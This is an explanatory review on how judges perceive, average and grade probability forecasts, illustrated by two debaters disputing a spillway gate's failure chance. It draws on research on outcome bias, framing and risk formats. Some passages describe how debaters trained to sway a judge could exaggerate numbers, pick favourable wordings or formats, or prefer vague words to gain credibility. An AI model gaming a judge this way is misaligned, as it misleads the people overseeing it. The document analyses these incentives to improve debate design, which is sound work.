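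Palmeira and Heath found a more useful cue when forecasters make several predictions. An adviser whose confidence varies between predictions seems more expert, and can benefit from this even if the variation lowers their average confidence. This cue makes some sense, because the forecaster who separated the old-hoist gates from the rest earned the better Brier score. But a debater could vary the numbers at random to look discerning, and a judge who hears about only one gate cannot see any variation.

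Choosing judges who enjoy hard thinking may not help either. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people with a greater need for cognition, meaning a taste for effortful thought, more strongly preferred the overconfident adviser. Palmeira and Heath measured a different trait, the habit of checking an intuitive answer, so both results can be true. Anyone who selects judges based on this research should test whether they check their intuitive answers.

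Another explanation for the mixed evidence is that people judge a hesitant expert by where they think the uncertainty comes from. In a talk on forecasting and expertise, Rude (2023) asks whether this could reconcile studies in which overprecise predictions make experts more credible with studies in which giving ranges doesn't reduce credibility. On this explanation, people take hesitation as ignorance if they think an expert could know the answer, but as honesty if they think the outcome is partly luck. The spillway involves both kinds of uncertainty, because an engineer can inspect a chain but cannot know how much rain will fall. A could present the dispute as one about inspections, and B as one about weather.

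Most of these studies used human advisers, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI system. The roughly 200 participants were more confident in their own decisions when the system expressed high certainty, though the difference was small (about 5.9 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). However, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly reject some confident AI judgments that accuse someone.

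### Splitting the difference

A judge who cannot decide between 10% and 30% may settle on 20%. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019) found in *Combining probability forecasts* that people usually average two numerical probabilities in this way, but not two verbal ones. Two forecasts of 60% leave people at about 60%, but two forecasts of "likely" often make them conclude that the event is very likely, as if the second forecast were fresh evidence. If debater A called a failure "unlikely" and debater B called it "fairly unlikely", a judge might leave the debate more reassured than either debater intended.

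A judge should become more confident after hearing new evidence, but not after hearing the same evidence again. Strueder and Windschitl note in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* that past research, mostly using numerical forecasts, has found that people are often insensitive to whether their advisers are independent. Two debaters who work from the same maintenance records are not independent, so their agreement on a point may show only that they read the same records.

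People do not always choose the midpoint between two forecasts. Roggeveen and Johar (2004), in *Integration of Discrepant Sales Forecasts*, asked 58 students to imagine that they managed an online grocery company and had to predict its sales. A market research company whose forecasts were typically off by 2% predicted 651,600 units. A second company, typically off by 10%, predicted either 70% fewer or 70% more. The first forecast deserved more weight in both cases. When the second forecast was higher, students moved an average of 115,911 units from the first, about a quarter of the gap. Students who saw a lower second forecast moved an average of 352,548 units, more than three-quarters of the gap.

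Roggeveen and Johar explain this by the range of sales that people imagine. After one forecast, the range runs from zero to that number. A lower second forecast falls inside the range and looks plausible, while the first now looks like an extreme. A higher second forecast extends the range, and people then go back to using the companies' typical errors to choose between the two forecasts. A later experiment ruled out the simpler explanations that people give more weight to bad news or assume that market research is inflated. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether students expected to explain their reasoning in a recorded interview.

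If people treated the spillway numbers the same way, the lower number would have the advantage, and the judge would end up near 15% whichever debater spoke first. This is speculative, because sales have no fixed upper limit, whereas everyone knows that a probability cannot exceed 100%, and the spillway debaters have no published margins of error.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Averaging is sensible when both forecasters are honest and the judge has no idea who is better. A stated probability that differs from the correct one by *d* adds *d*² to the expected Brier score. Suppose A says 10%, B says 30%, and 30% is correct. Accepting A's number adds 0.04, accepting B's adds nothing, and averaging the two adds 0.01. Choosing between them by coin toss adds 0.02 on average, twice the penalty from averaging. To do better than averaging by picking a winner, the judge must pick correctly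 more than 75% of the time.

The debaters will change their numbers, though, if they know that the judge will average them. Suppose training rewards A for a lower final estimate and B for a higher one. Each percentage point a debater adds to or subtracts from its claim moves the judge's estimate by half a point, even without new evidence.

| A claims | B claims | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 20% |
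| 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

When A says 10%, B must claim 50% to bring the judge to the correct answer. In general, a debater who wants the judge to reach *t* when the opponent says *x* must claim 2*t* − *x*. A can respond by dropping to 0%, and B must then claim 60%. If B wants the highest possible estimate rather than the correct one, the debaters end at 0% and 100%, and the judge estimates 50% for every gate, whatever its condition.

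Small exaggerations can also change the decision. At the prices in the earlier repair example, the repair is worth buying only if the chance of failure is above 20%, which is exactly the average of the original claims. If A lowers its claim from 10% to 8%, the average falls to 19% and the owner does not buy the repair.

Requiring the judge to name one winner removes the direct reward for moving the average, but a judge who privately settles on 20% is equally far from both debaters. That judge may pick whoever sounded more confident or worded the event more favourably.

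Judges can resist exaggeration by penalising it. When B claims 60%, A can point out that only 30% of the old-hoist gates on record failed, and ask what evidence justifies doubling that figure. The objection works only if the judge then stops relying on B's number instead of averaging it with A's. Discounting every claim in advance is no substitute, because a judge who assumes that B always adds 20 points will take an honest 30% to mean 10%, and B will have to say 50% to be understood.

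## How people grade a probability once the outcome is known

When the flood season ends, the outcome of the spillway dispute is known, and a judge who reviews the debate then has information that neither debater had. In experiments, people seldom treat an outcome as complete proof of who was right, but it affects their grades even when it should be irrelevant. Their grades also depend on whether the forecaster's wording happens to match the result.

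A single outcome deserves some weight if the judge could not follow all the evidence. Suppose the judge thinks after the debate that A, who says 10%, and B, who says 30%, are equally likely to be right. If the gate fails, the judge should become 75% sure of B, because failure is three times as likely on B's estimate. If the gate holds, the judge should become only about 56% sure of A, because the gate also had a 70% chance of holding on B's estimate. A judge who was 90% sure of B before the outcome should still be 87.5% sure after the gate holds. Treating the outcome as proof is therefore a bigger mistake when the gate holds.

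### Good decisions that turn out badly

Outcome bias means judging a decision or forecast by its outcome rather than by what was knowable beforehand. But Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, accept that a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. To rule out that inference, they told 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

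In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in another. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

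Across seven matched pairs of medical cases, a successful outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9.3%. In the rest, they gave both versions the same rating, often because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version. The table also includes versions in which the patient made the decision. Its last column divides the gap between ratings after success and after failure by the typical spread of the ratings.

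| Study | Decision-maker | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect looks larger in the replication, although the change of design makes the sizes hard to compare. Participants rated the decision lower after a death than after a success, but the average rating after a death was still above zero, so on average they did not think the decision was wrong. Neither experiment had a group that did not learn the outcome, so the gap could come from extra credit for success, extra blame for failure, or both.

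Telling judges to ignore the outcome may not be enough. Some of Baron and Hershey's participants said, when asked, that outcomes should not count, but their ratings had changed with the outcome anyway. Most people in the replication thought that the outcome should count, and the 44 who disagreed still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96). Experience may help more, since Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that seniority weakens the bias in medicine. But senior doctors might just be less willing to change their first judgement.

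Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn to judge decisions by their results because this usually works, and then keep doing so in cases where it doesn't. They also suggest that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A death on the operating table, for example, brings the 8% risk to mind. If the spillway gate fails, a judge who rereads the debate will probably notice B's points about the old hoist more than A's points about how rarely gates fail.

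The surgery experiments may understate the problem for debate, because everyone in them was told that the probability was 8%. In the spillway dispute, the debaters disagree about the probability, so the outcome can also change the judge's view of how likely a failure had been. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, called hindsight bias, in 1975. People who knew how a story ended overestimated how probable that ending would seem to readers who didn't know it. After a failure, a judge could come to think that even 30% was too low.

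The surgery results also concern decisions, and an outcome that is bad for a decision-maker can make a forecaster look good. If the gate fails, the dam's owner suffers a loss but B's warning seems right. These results therefore apply most directly to the owner. If B is right, paying for the repair is a sound decision, but the gate would have held without it in seven seasons out of ten, and the money may then look wasted. Auditors face the same problem when supervisors penalise them for expensive extra checks that find no misstatement.

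### Wording that matches the outcome

Research on how people grade the debaters themselves has to separate how people react to a welcome result from how they react to a forecast that came true. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* (Yeung, 2014) did this in seven experiments, using invented sports games, elections and company news in which participants had no reason to prefer either result. Participants graded a probability for a single yes-or-no event, so the experiments are closer to the spillway dispute than the surgery cases are.

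In one experiment, 112 Americans read about a student's prediction for a football game between universities A and B. Half read that University B had a 30% chance of winning, and the other half read the same forecast stated as a 70% chance for University A. University B then won, so both versions have a Brier score of 0.49. Only 21% of participants called the forecast wrong when it named University B, but 52% did when it named University A. The average ratings on a nine-point accuracy scale were 4.91 for the University B version and 3.34 for the University A version. Students in Beijing showed a similar gap in their accuracy ratings, but the difference in how many called the forecast wrong was not statistically significant.

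Yeung's explanation is that people reduce "a 30% chance that B will win" to something like "B might win" and compare that with the result. They do not ignore the number, but they give it too little weight. This shows clearly in an experiment about a student vote on bus passes, which used a seven-point scale:

| Wording of the forecast | Rating if the proposition passed | Rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
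| 70% chance that it passes | 5.97 | 2.64 |
| 30% chance that it fails | 3.79 | 3.74 |

The forecast was much more accurate if the proposition passed (a Brier score of 0.09) than if it failed (0.49). People who saw the 70% wording rated the forecast higher when the proposition passed, but those who saw the 30% wording gave almost the same rating whether it passed or failed.

People can even prefer a less accurate forecast when its wording matches the outcome. In another experiment, one analyst gave a company an 80% chance of going public and another gave it a 15% chance of *not* going public. The company did not go public. The first analyst's forecast was slightly better, since it implied a 20% chance of that result rather than 15%, but 66% of the 85 participants thought the second analyst had made the better predictions. People who scored higher on a test of numerical skill were less likely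 to choose the second analyst.

Participants were also more likely to prefer the analyst who made the matching forecast when they read that forecast first (35 of 44) than when they read it second (21 of 41).

An opponent can partly solve the problem by pointing out that two wordings are equivalent. Yeung showed 115 people a forecast in one wording, asked them to rate it, and then explained the other wording. Almost three-quarters agreed that the two were logically the same. When they rated the original forecast again, the gap in ratings between the matching and mismatched wordings shrank from 1.22 points to 0.70 on a seven-point scale, but remained statistically significant.

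In the spillway debate, suppose A says there is a 10% chance that the gate fails and B says there is a 70% chance that it holds. If the gate fails, only A's wording matches the outcome, although B has the better Brier score (0.49 against 0.81). The scores differ by more than those of Yeung's two analysts, so the difference might be enough to outweigh the effect of the wording. If both debaters give the chance of the same event, the judge cannot favour one of them for this reason.

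### Naming the winner

People also prefer a forecaster who names the winner to one who comes closer to the result. *The Pick-the-Winner-Picker Heuristic* (Naborn and Bogard, 2025) reports this finding across fifteen studies. In one, 164 participants compared two pundits' predictions for an election. One predicted that Smith would win by 9 percentage points, and the other that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. The first pundit was 6 points off and the second only 4, but participants preferred the first.

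Naborn and Bogard argue that people judge a forecast by whether it got the category right and by how large its error was, and that the weight they give each depends on what matters in the situation. They asked 443 people about two basketball fans. One fan predicted that the Wildcats would lead by 10, the other that the Bulldogs would lead by 3, and the Wildcats led by 2. For some participants these were final scores, and for others they were halftime scores, when a lead does not yet decide the winner. The preference for the fan who had named the right team was weaker in the halftime version.

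An anonymous critic objects that this looks like sensible reasoning, because people often care about who wins, and that psychologists are too quick to call such a rule a mistake. The critic also questions a study that Naborn and Bogard take as evidence that people reward luck. A weather forecast gave a 60% chance of rain in the part of a district where most of a candidate's supporters lived, and rain would have kept many of them at home. No rain fell, the candidate won, and participants preferred the election forecaster who had picked that candidate. But participants did not know whether either forecaster had taken the chance of rain into account, so they could reasonably have seen some skill in the correct prediction.

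Naborn and Bogard acknowledge that the rule might be sensible for someone who cares only about the winner. They reply that an important result is not necessarily good evidence of a forecaster's skill. In a simulation using professional forecasts of American football games, forecasters who had named the winner were about 4% less likely to name the next winner than forecasters who had made the smaller error. The simulation is better evidence than the rain study because it tests whether the rule leads people to the better forecaster, but the difference is small and comes from one sport.

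These studies concern predicted margins, which anyone can compare with the result, but the gate's chance of failure can't be checked this way. The rule would not favour either spillway debater, because a judge who follows Konold's outcome approach would think both had predicted that the gate would hold. It would matter more if the debaters argued for 40% and 60%.

How people feel about errors of different sizes could still affect the spillway verdict. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, ran 16 studies on point estimates, which are single-number predictions such as tomorrow's high temperature. People cared more about being exactly right than about keeping their average error small. The first degree of error bothered them more than the second. The Brier score does the opposite, because it squares the error and so penalizes each extra step more than the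 one before.

A judge who grades probabilities by their plain distance from the outcome, without squaring it, will tend to favour the wrong spillway debater:

| Measure of error (lower is better) | Debater | Gate fails | Gate holds | Average if the chance of failure is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | A (10%) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Distance | B (30%) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Squared distance (Brier) | A (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
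| Squared distance (Brier) | B (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

On plain distance, A does better on average even though B's number is correct. A debater who said 0% would do better than both, with an average distance of 0.30. Grading many gates would not correct this, because the problem comes from the measure rather than from one season's luck. Dietvorst's participants did not grade probabilities, so whether judges would treat them this way is untested.

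### Wide ranges and near misses

Forecasters often give a range instead of a single number. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked people to grade such forecasts after a flood or a volcanic eruption. In one experiment, two geologists predicted how far floodwater would spread from a river. Geologist A gave a 50% probability that it would reach between 4 and 7 km, and Geologist B gave a 90% probability of between 2 and 9 km. Both could have had the same expectations, since a 50% range has to be narrower than a 90% range.

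The water then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on the version, always outside A's range and within B's. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), the 248 participants gave B an average of 6.06 and A 3.17. They marked A down further for larger misses, but B's rating was high even at the edges of its range. People treated A's forecast as wrong although A had said there was an even chance that the water would end up outside its range.

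Before the outcome is known, a narrow range can make a better impression. In one experiment, participants compared two geologists who each gave a range for how far lava would flow, without probabilities. 88% thought the geologist with the narrower range was more certain, and 87% thought that geologist used more advanced models. After the lava had flowed beyond the narrower range, participants rated the geologist with the wider range as more correct. A debater could therefore benefit from giving a narrow range if the judge rules before the event, and a wide one if the judge rules afterwards.

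This could happen in the spillway debate if the debaters predicted something measurable, such as the peak load on the hoist. It is less likely if they predicted the chance of failure. If B says the chance is between 20% and 40%, no later measurement will fall inside or outside that range. Teigen and colleagues also found that when a forecaster described the upper limit as a value that "can" occur, people considered even higher outcomes consistent with the forecast. An engineer who says the load can reach 95% of the hoist's limit would lose little credit if it reached 98%.

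People sometimes prefer a forecaster who was wrong. In *When wrong predictions provide more support than right ones* (2002), McKenzie and Amin asked students to imagine two people predicting the height of the next person to enter a classroom. One said over 6 feet 8 inches, the other said under, and the person who came in was 6 feet 7 inches. Of the students who did not have to explain their answer, 56% thought the one who said over was the better predictor. When McKenzie and Amin lowered all the heights by a foot, so that neither prediction was surprising, few students preferred the one who was wrong.

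The same thing happened with two theories of earthquakes. One predicted a quake above magnitude 6.0, and the other predicted one below 6.0. Only one in a thousand quakes in the area exceeded 6.0. After a quake of 5.9, 54% of the students who gave no explanation thought the first theory was more likely to be true. McKenzie and Amin show that this can be good reasoning if people treat the predictions as probable rather than certain, as most participants in a separate survey did. For example, if the first theory gives a 10% chance of a quake between 5.8 and 6.0 and the second gives a 1% chance, a quake of 5.9 is ten times as likely under the first theory.

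Their students forgave a near miss when the rival who was right had said almost nothing. In Teigen's study, both geologists made informative forecasts, but people marked down the one who missed. In the spillway dispute, a near miss might be a gate that jams for twenty minutes and then opens just in time. If the debaters agreed not to count short jams, the gate counts as having worked, and A gets the better Brier score. A judge could still reasonably see the jam as support for B if gates with a 30% chance of failure jam this way more often than gates with a 10% chance.

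### Reviewing only the failures

The choice of cases can mislead even a judge who uses the Brier score correctly. People are more likely to look back at a forecast after a disaster than after a quiet season. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) warns that grading forecasts only on extreme events can discredit skilful forecasters, especially when the events are hard to predict.

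The 1,000 gates on record show how this happens. The careful forecaster gave 30% to the gates with old hoists and 5% to the rest, while an alarmist would give 90% to every gate.

| Forecaster | Brier score on the 100 gates that failed | Brier score on all 1,000 gates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Alarmist | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Judged on the failures alone, the alarmist looks almost perfect, because the review leaves out the 900 gates that held. Reviewing only the gates that held would instead favour a forecaster who always said 0%. A dam authority that reopened debates only after a failure would therefore tend to side with whoever gave the higher number, even where the lower number was correct. To avoid this, it would have to choose which debates to review before it knew how the gates had performed.

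## Which ways of presenting a probability help

Many of the mistakes described so far depend on wording, which the designer of a debate can change cheaply. But a format that helps in one way may not help in another. It may help a judge understand what 30% refers to without helping the judge reason correctly from 30% and the other facts in the case. Neither benefit guarantees that people will keep trusting the forecaster if the less likely outcome happens. Debater B's claim about the spillway could take any of these forms:

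| Format | B's claim |
|---|---|
| Bare percentage | The gate has a 30% chance of failing this season. |
| Percentage with its reference class | In a season, 30% of gates with the old hoist fail. |
| Natural frequencies | Of 200 gates with the old hoist, 60 failed in one season. |
| Icon array | A picture of 100 old-hoist gates, 30 of them red. |
| Both framings | The gate has a 30% chance of failing and a 70% chance of holding. |
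| Number with a word | The gate has a 30% chance of failing (unlikely). |
| Range | The gate has a 20–40% chance of failing. |

### Naming the reference class

Listeners who hear a bare percentage have to guess its reference class (what it is a percentage of), as the rain surveys showed. In *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?*, Gigerenzer and Galesic (2012) asked 190 adults in Berlin what a warning that an antidepressant carried a "30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem" meant. The intended meaning was that 30–50% of patients would have a problem. Among people aged 18 to 35, 78% of the more numerate and 65% of the less numerate chose that meaning. Among those aged 60 to 77, only 38% and 33% did, and another third thought that each patient would have a problem in 30–50% of sexual encounters. Gigerenzer and Galesic conclude that the wording was at fault and that numeracy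 made almost no difference, though the gap between the two younger groups suggests that it helped a little.

Gigerenzer and Galesic recommend counts because you can't give a count without saying what is being counted, but a percentage can name its class too. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, accepts both "10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" and "10% of those with pre-diabetes", provided the sentence also gives the period. It advises against saying only that the chance of diabetes is 10%. For the gate, B should therefore mention both the old hoist and the season. There is better evidence that people are confused about the class than that naming it helps. Gigerenzer and Galesic did not test a clearer version of their warning, and they note that some patients misread a risk even when they know its class.

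Naming the class that a percentage refers to may do little to help people reason with it. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reviews experiments in which people had to combine several percentages. People did about equally well whether the percentages described one person's chance or a proportion of a group, although a later re-analysis of one data set found fewer correct answers when the problem was about an individual.

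### Counts of cases

Natural frequencies, which express probabilities as counts of cases, help most when the judge has to combine several probabilities. Suppose the spillway debaters agree about the records but quote them as percentages. They say that 10% of all gates failed, that 60% of the gates that failed had the old hoist, and that 15.6% of the gates that held had it too. To find the chance that an old-hoist gate fails, the judge needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when a new fact comes in:

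(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.156) ≈ 0.30

The same records are much easier to use as counts. Of 1,000 gates, 100 failed, and 60 of those had the old hoist. The other 900 held, and 140 of those had the old hoist. So 60 of the 200 old-hoist gates failed, which is 30%. A judge working from the percentages might stop at 60%, the share of failures that involved an old hoist, and wrongly conclude that the gate will probably fail.

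McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 effects from 30 papers on problems of this kind and found that natural frequencies improved performance. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report from the published meta-analysis that about 4% of answers were correct when people read conditional probabilities and about 24% when they read natural frequencies. This is a large improvement, but about three-quarters of the answers given with natural frequencies were still wrong.

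In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009) found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers, so the people who most need help may benefit least. Generous scoring can also exaggerate the benefit. Pighin et al. (2016) argue that one reported success came from a marking rule that accepted answers produced by common errors.

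The benefit also depends on the question. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment on joint probabilities, such as the chance that a gate both has the old hoist and fails. In three of five layouts, people did better with probabilities than with counts, because the layout already displayed the joint probability. With counts, they had to find the right two numbers and combine them.

The Cochrane review of risk formats reaches a more cautious conclusion than the meta-analysis. Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) conclude from 35 studies, in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, that people "probably" understand natural frequencies better than percentages for diagnostic and screening tests. None of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards.

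### Counts that frighten

Rewriting a single percentage as a count has less effect than rewriting a whole problem. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 161 articles on how people react to one health probability. It found strong evidence that a chance seems equally large as a percentage or as a number out of 100. But in 16 of 22 findings, people thought a chance was larger, or worried about it more, when it was written as "1 in X". A's estimate may therefore sound more alarming as "1 in 10" than as "10 in 100".

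Research on violence found a much larger effect. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) report that people who read that a patient's risk of violence was "2 out of 10" judged the patient much more dangerous than did people who read "20%". *Communicating Violence Risk* reports that clinicians in that research were also more likely to keep the patient in hospital if they read "20 out of 100 patients" instead of "20% likely".

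Slovic and colleagues think that counts bring frightening images to mind, which may explain why the health studies found no such difference. A reader who sees "20 out of 100 patients" can picture twenty violent people, but a count of people with high cholesterol is less vivid. The health studies that compared percentages with counts also measured only how large the chance seemed, not how people felt about it. A failed gate above a town is easy to picture, so counts might make a flood seem more likely while helping the judge with the arithmetic.

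### Icon arrays and dot plots

An icon array is a visual aid that shows each case as a small symbol and colours the cases in which the event happens. Fenwick and colleagues report that visual aids raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 26% in problems stated as probabilities, and from 24% to 47% in problems stated as natural frequencies (counts). Adding a visual aid therefore helped about as much as restating the probabilities as counts, and doing both helped most.

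Psychologists disagree about why counts and pictures help. One explanation is that people learned about the world by counting events, so they handle counts more easily than percentages. Another is that counts show which groups lie inside which, such as the 60 failures inside the 200 old-hoist gates inside the full 1,000. This second explanation predicts that any display that makes these groups visible will help. Experiments by Miroslav Sirota and colleagues, which Fenwick and colleagues describe, support that prediction. More realistic icons did not improve reasoning, and pictures helped only when they clarified a relation between groups that the text had left unclear. A designer could therefore use plain squares for the gates, but should draw a border around the ones with the old hoist.

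Pictures also seem easier to understand than written frequencies. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people found icons less difficult in both a breast cancer case (an average difficulty of 3.04 against 4.07) and a hypertension case (2.89 against 3.65). But *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* reports that people's prior beliefs influenced their estimates, particularly when they saw icons. A judge who distrusts old machinery might look at 30 red gates and notice only that there are a lot of them.

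A picture of a probability should include the cases in which nothing happened. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance seems larger when the display shows only the affected cases. When an array shows all the cases, the chance tends to seem somewhat smaller than when it is written as a number. Adding a full array to a written count such as "30 in 100" did not change how large the chance seemed, so using both is the safest choice.

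A quantile dot plot extends the idea to a measured quantity. Each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, and its position shows a possible value. In the earlier example, the gate fails if the load on its hoist exceeds a limit. If each forecast is plotted as 20 dots, 6 lie beyond the limit in B's forecast and 2 in A's. The judge can see both that the hoist will work close to its limit and how often the load will exceed it, which should make it harder to mistake a 30% chance of failure for a load of 30%. The icon-array experiments can't show whether it does, because their questions were about simple chances.

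### Stating both framings

People react differently to a 30% chance that something will fail than to a 70% chance that it will hold. Ancker and colleagues report 11 findings on desirable events, such as a vaccine working. In all 11, people thought the event more likely when the forecast gave the chance that it would happen than when it gave the chance that it would not. For undesirable events, four findings showed the same effect and four showed none.

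Stating both halves should reduce this effect. It should also make judges less likely to grade a forecast by whether its wording matches the outcome, because one half will match whatever happens. However, these experiments mostly compared one framing with the other and did not test the two together. The nearest evidence is Yeung's experiment, in which explaining the alternative wording reduced the gap in ratings by less than half. A designer should expect a similarly partial improvement. The second half is still worth including because it takes only a few words and adds no new claim.

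### Words and surprising outcomes

Words such as "common" and "unlikely" make a probability harder to understand. The European Commission has an official list of words for how often medicines cause side effects, in which "common" means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Ancker and colleagues rate twelve findings about these words as highly credible, and all twelve showed that the word made a side effect seem more likely, more worrying or both, compared with the matching number. Adding the number helps. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who read both words and numbers.

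Forecasters who express a probability in words can also lose credibility when an unlikely outcome occurs. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) gave 291 people a volcanologist's forecast of how far lava would flow. Depending on the version, the forecast described a flow of 3.5 km as "unlikely", as having a "20% likelihood", or in both ways. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had flowed further than 3.5 km.

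The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, most with "unlikely" and least with "20% likelihood". When the word and number appeared together, their order mattered. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" did significantly worse than the number alone, while people judged "20% likelihood (unlikely)" to be significantly more correct than the word alone. Like Collins and Mandel, Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening. They cite experiments in which people completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km" with a distance beyond any in the data they had seen, as if "unlikely" meant "never".

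These results do not show that people always trust numbers more, because Jenkins and colleagues tested only forecasts that seemed to have gone wrong. Collins and Mandel tested both outcomes in two experiments with 859 participants in all. A financial adviser said either that a share was unlikely to rise substantially or that it had about a 20% chance of doing so (25% in the second experiment). Participants found the adviser who gave a number more credible when the share rose substantially (by 0.96 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.80 in the other), but found the adviser who said "unlikely" more credible when it did not (by 0.80 and 0.46).

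An event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen, so a forecaster who wants to look credible may do better with the vague word than with the number. Weighting the first experiment's results by how often each outcome should occur gives the number an advantage of 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.19 from the times the event happens, and the word an advantage of 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64 from the times it doesn't. In the second experiment, the advantages are 0.20 for the number and about 0.35 for the word. This rough comparison suggests that rewarding debaters for how credible they seem after the outcome would teach them to say "unlikely" and leave out the number. In the spillway case, giving the number protects B's credibility in the three seasons out of ten when the gate fails, but using the word would earn B more credit in the other seven.

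In the volcano experiment, the format had no significant effect on whether participants said they would evacuate a city after the surprise. In a second experiment, about a flood and a forest fire, it had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay for home insurance.

### Ranges

A forecaster can give a range such as 20–40% to show the judge that the evidence does not support one exact number. Researchers have suggested that a range should also protect the forecaster, who has admitted the uncertainty in advance, from blame. Jenkins and colleagues cite the weather researchers Joslyn and LeClerc for a version of this idea. They also cite an experiment on terrorism forecasts in which people blamed a forecaster less for a range than for a single percentage.

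Their own experiments did not find this benefit. In the flood and fire experiment, 243 people read that an event was "unlikely", had a "20% likelihood" or had a "10–30% likelihood". When the event happened, credibility again fell most with "unlikely", and it fell by similar amounts with the single number and the range. A third experiment, with 246 people, compared 20%, 10–30% and 15–25%, and again found no significant difference.

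The effect of ranges on understanding is also unclear. Ancker and colleagues reviewed 12 findings that compared a single estimate with a display of its uncertainty. In some, the uncertainty made the chance seem larger or more worrying, and in others it made no difference. The reviewers considered the evidence too inconsistent to support a conclusion. On this evidence, a debater should give a range when the records really are thin, but should not expect it to prevent misreading or blame.

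### When a debater chooses the format

In nearly all of these studies, a neutral experimenter chose the format, but a debater would choose whichever one favours its side. B could show pictures of only the gates that failed, while A could show the full array or talk about the chance that the gate holds. B could also tell the story of two gates that jammed in a storm. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that anecdotes about a harmful event make it seem more likely, even when the reader also has the number. One large study in their review found that extra decimal places, as in 30.45% instead of 30%, also make the event seem more likely.

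Debaters have more choice in how to present a probability when they compare it with another. Akl and colleagues found that a relative reduction in risk may seem larger than the same reduction stated in absolute terms, and is more likely to persuade. If a new hoist would lower the gate's chance of failure from 30% to 5%, B could truthfully say that it removes 83% of the risk or that it prevents 25 failures per 100 gates. A reduction from 0.6% to 0.1% also removes 83% of the risk, but it prevents only one failure per 200 gates.

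A designer can stop most of this by fixing the format before the debate, so that both sides must complete the same sentence and the same chart. But the debaters can still choose different reference classes. A can count all 1,000 gates and draw a clear array, with 10 red gates in every 100, that describes the wrong group. A good format may even help A, because a judge who follows the arithmetic easily may feel no need to ask which gates the array includes.

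A better display shows both classes at once:

| | Failed | Held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old hoist | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Other designs | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All gates | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

This display shows both debaters' numbers, A's in the bottom row and B's in the top one, so the judge can see that they disagree about which row applies to the gate. The display works less well as the debaters add features. Fenwick and colleagues cite a calculation that a full tree of natural frequencies for 20 features would need more than 2 million counts. Someone has to choose which few features to show, and a debater who chooses can leave out the hoist.

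### What short training achieves

Training can greatly improve reasoning from probabilities. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which almost nobody could solve Bayesian problems before training. Afterwards, people taught to put probabilities into Bayes' theorem solved about 60%, and people taught to turn them into counts solved 75–90%. Five weeks later, the group taught the theorem had fallen to about 20%, while the group taught to use counts remained highly accurate. But people whom the researchers paid to remember the theorem still solved about 70%, and some of them had practised to earn the money. In another study, medical students took a one-hour tutorial. Two months later, 47% of those taught to use counts solved the problem, compared with 16% of those taught the formula.

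Stating a problem in natural frequencies (counts of cases) can help readers as much as training them. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, students solved more problems stated as probabilities after an hour of training, but no more than they had solved before the training when problems were stated as natural frequencies. A designer who controls the format should therefore give judges the counts. Training matters more if judges must convert a debater's percentages themselves.

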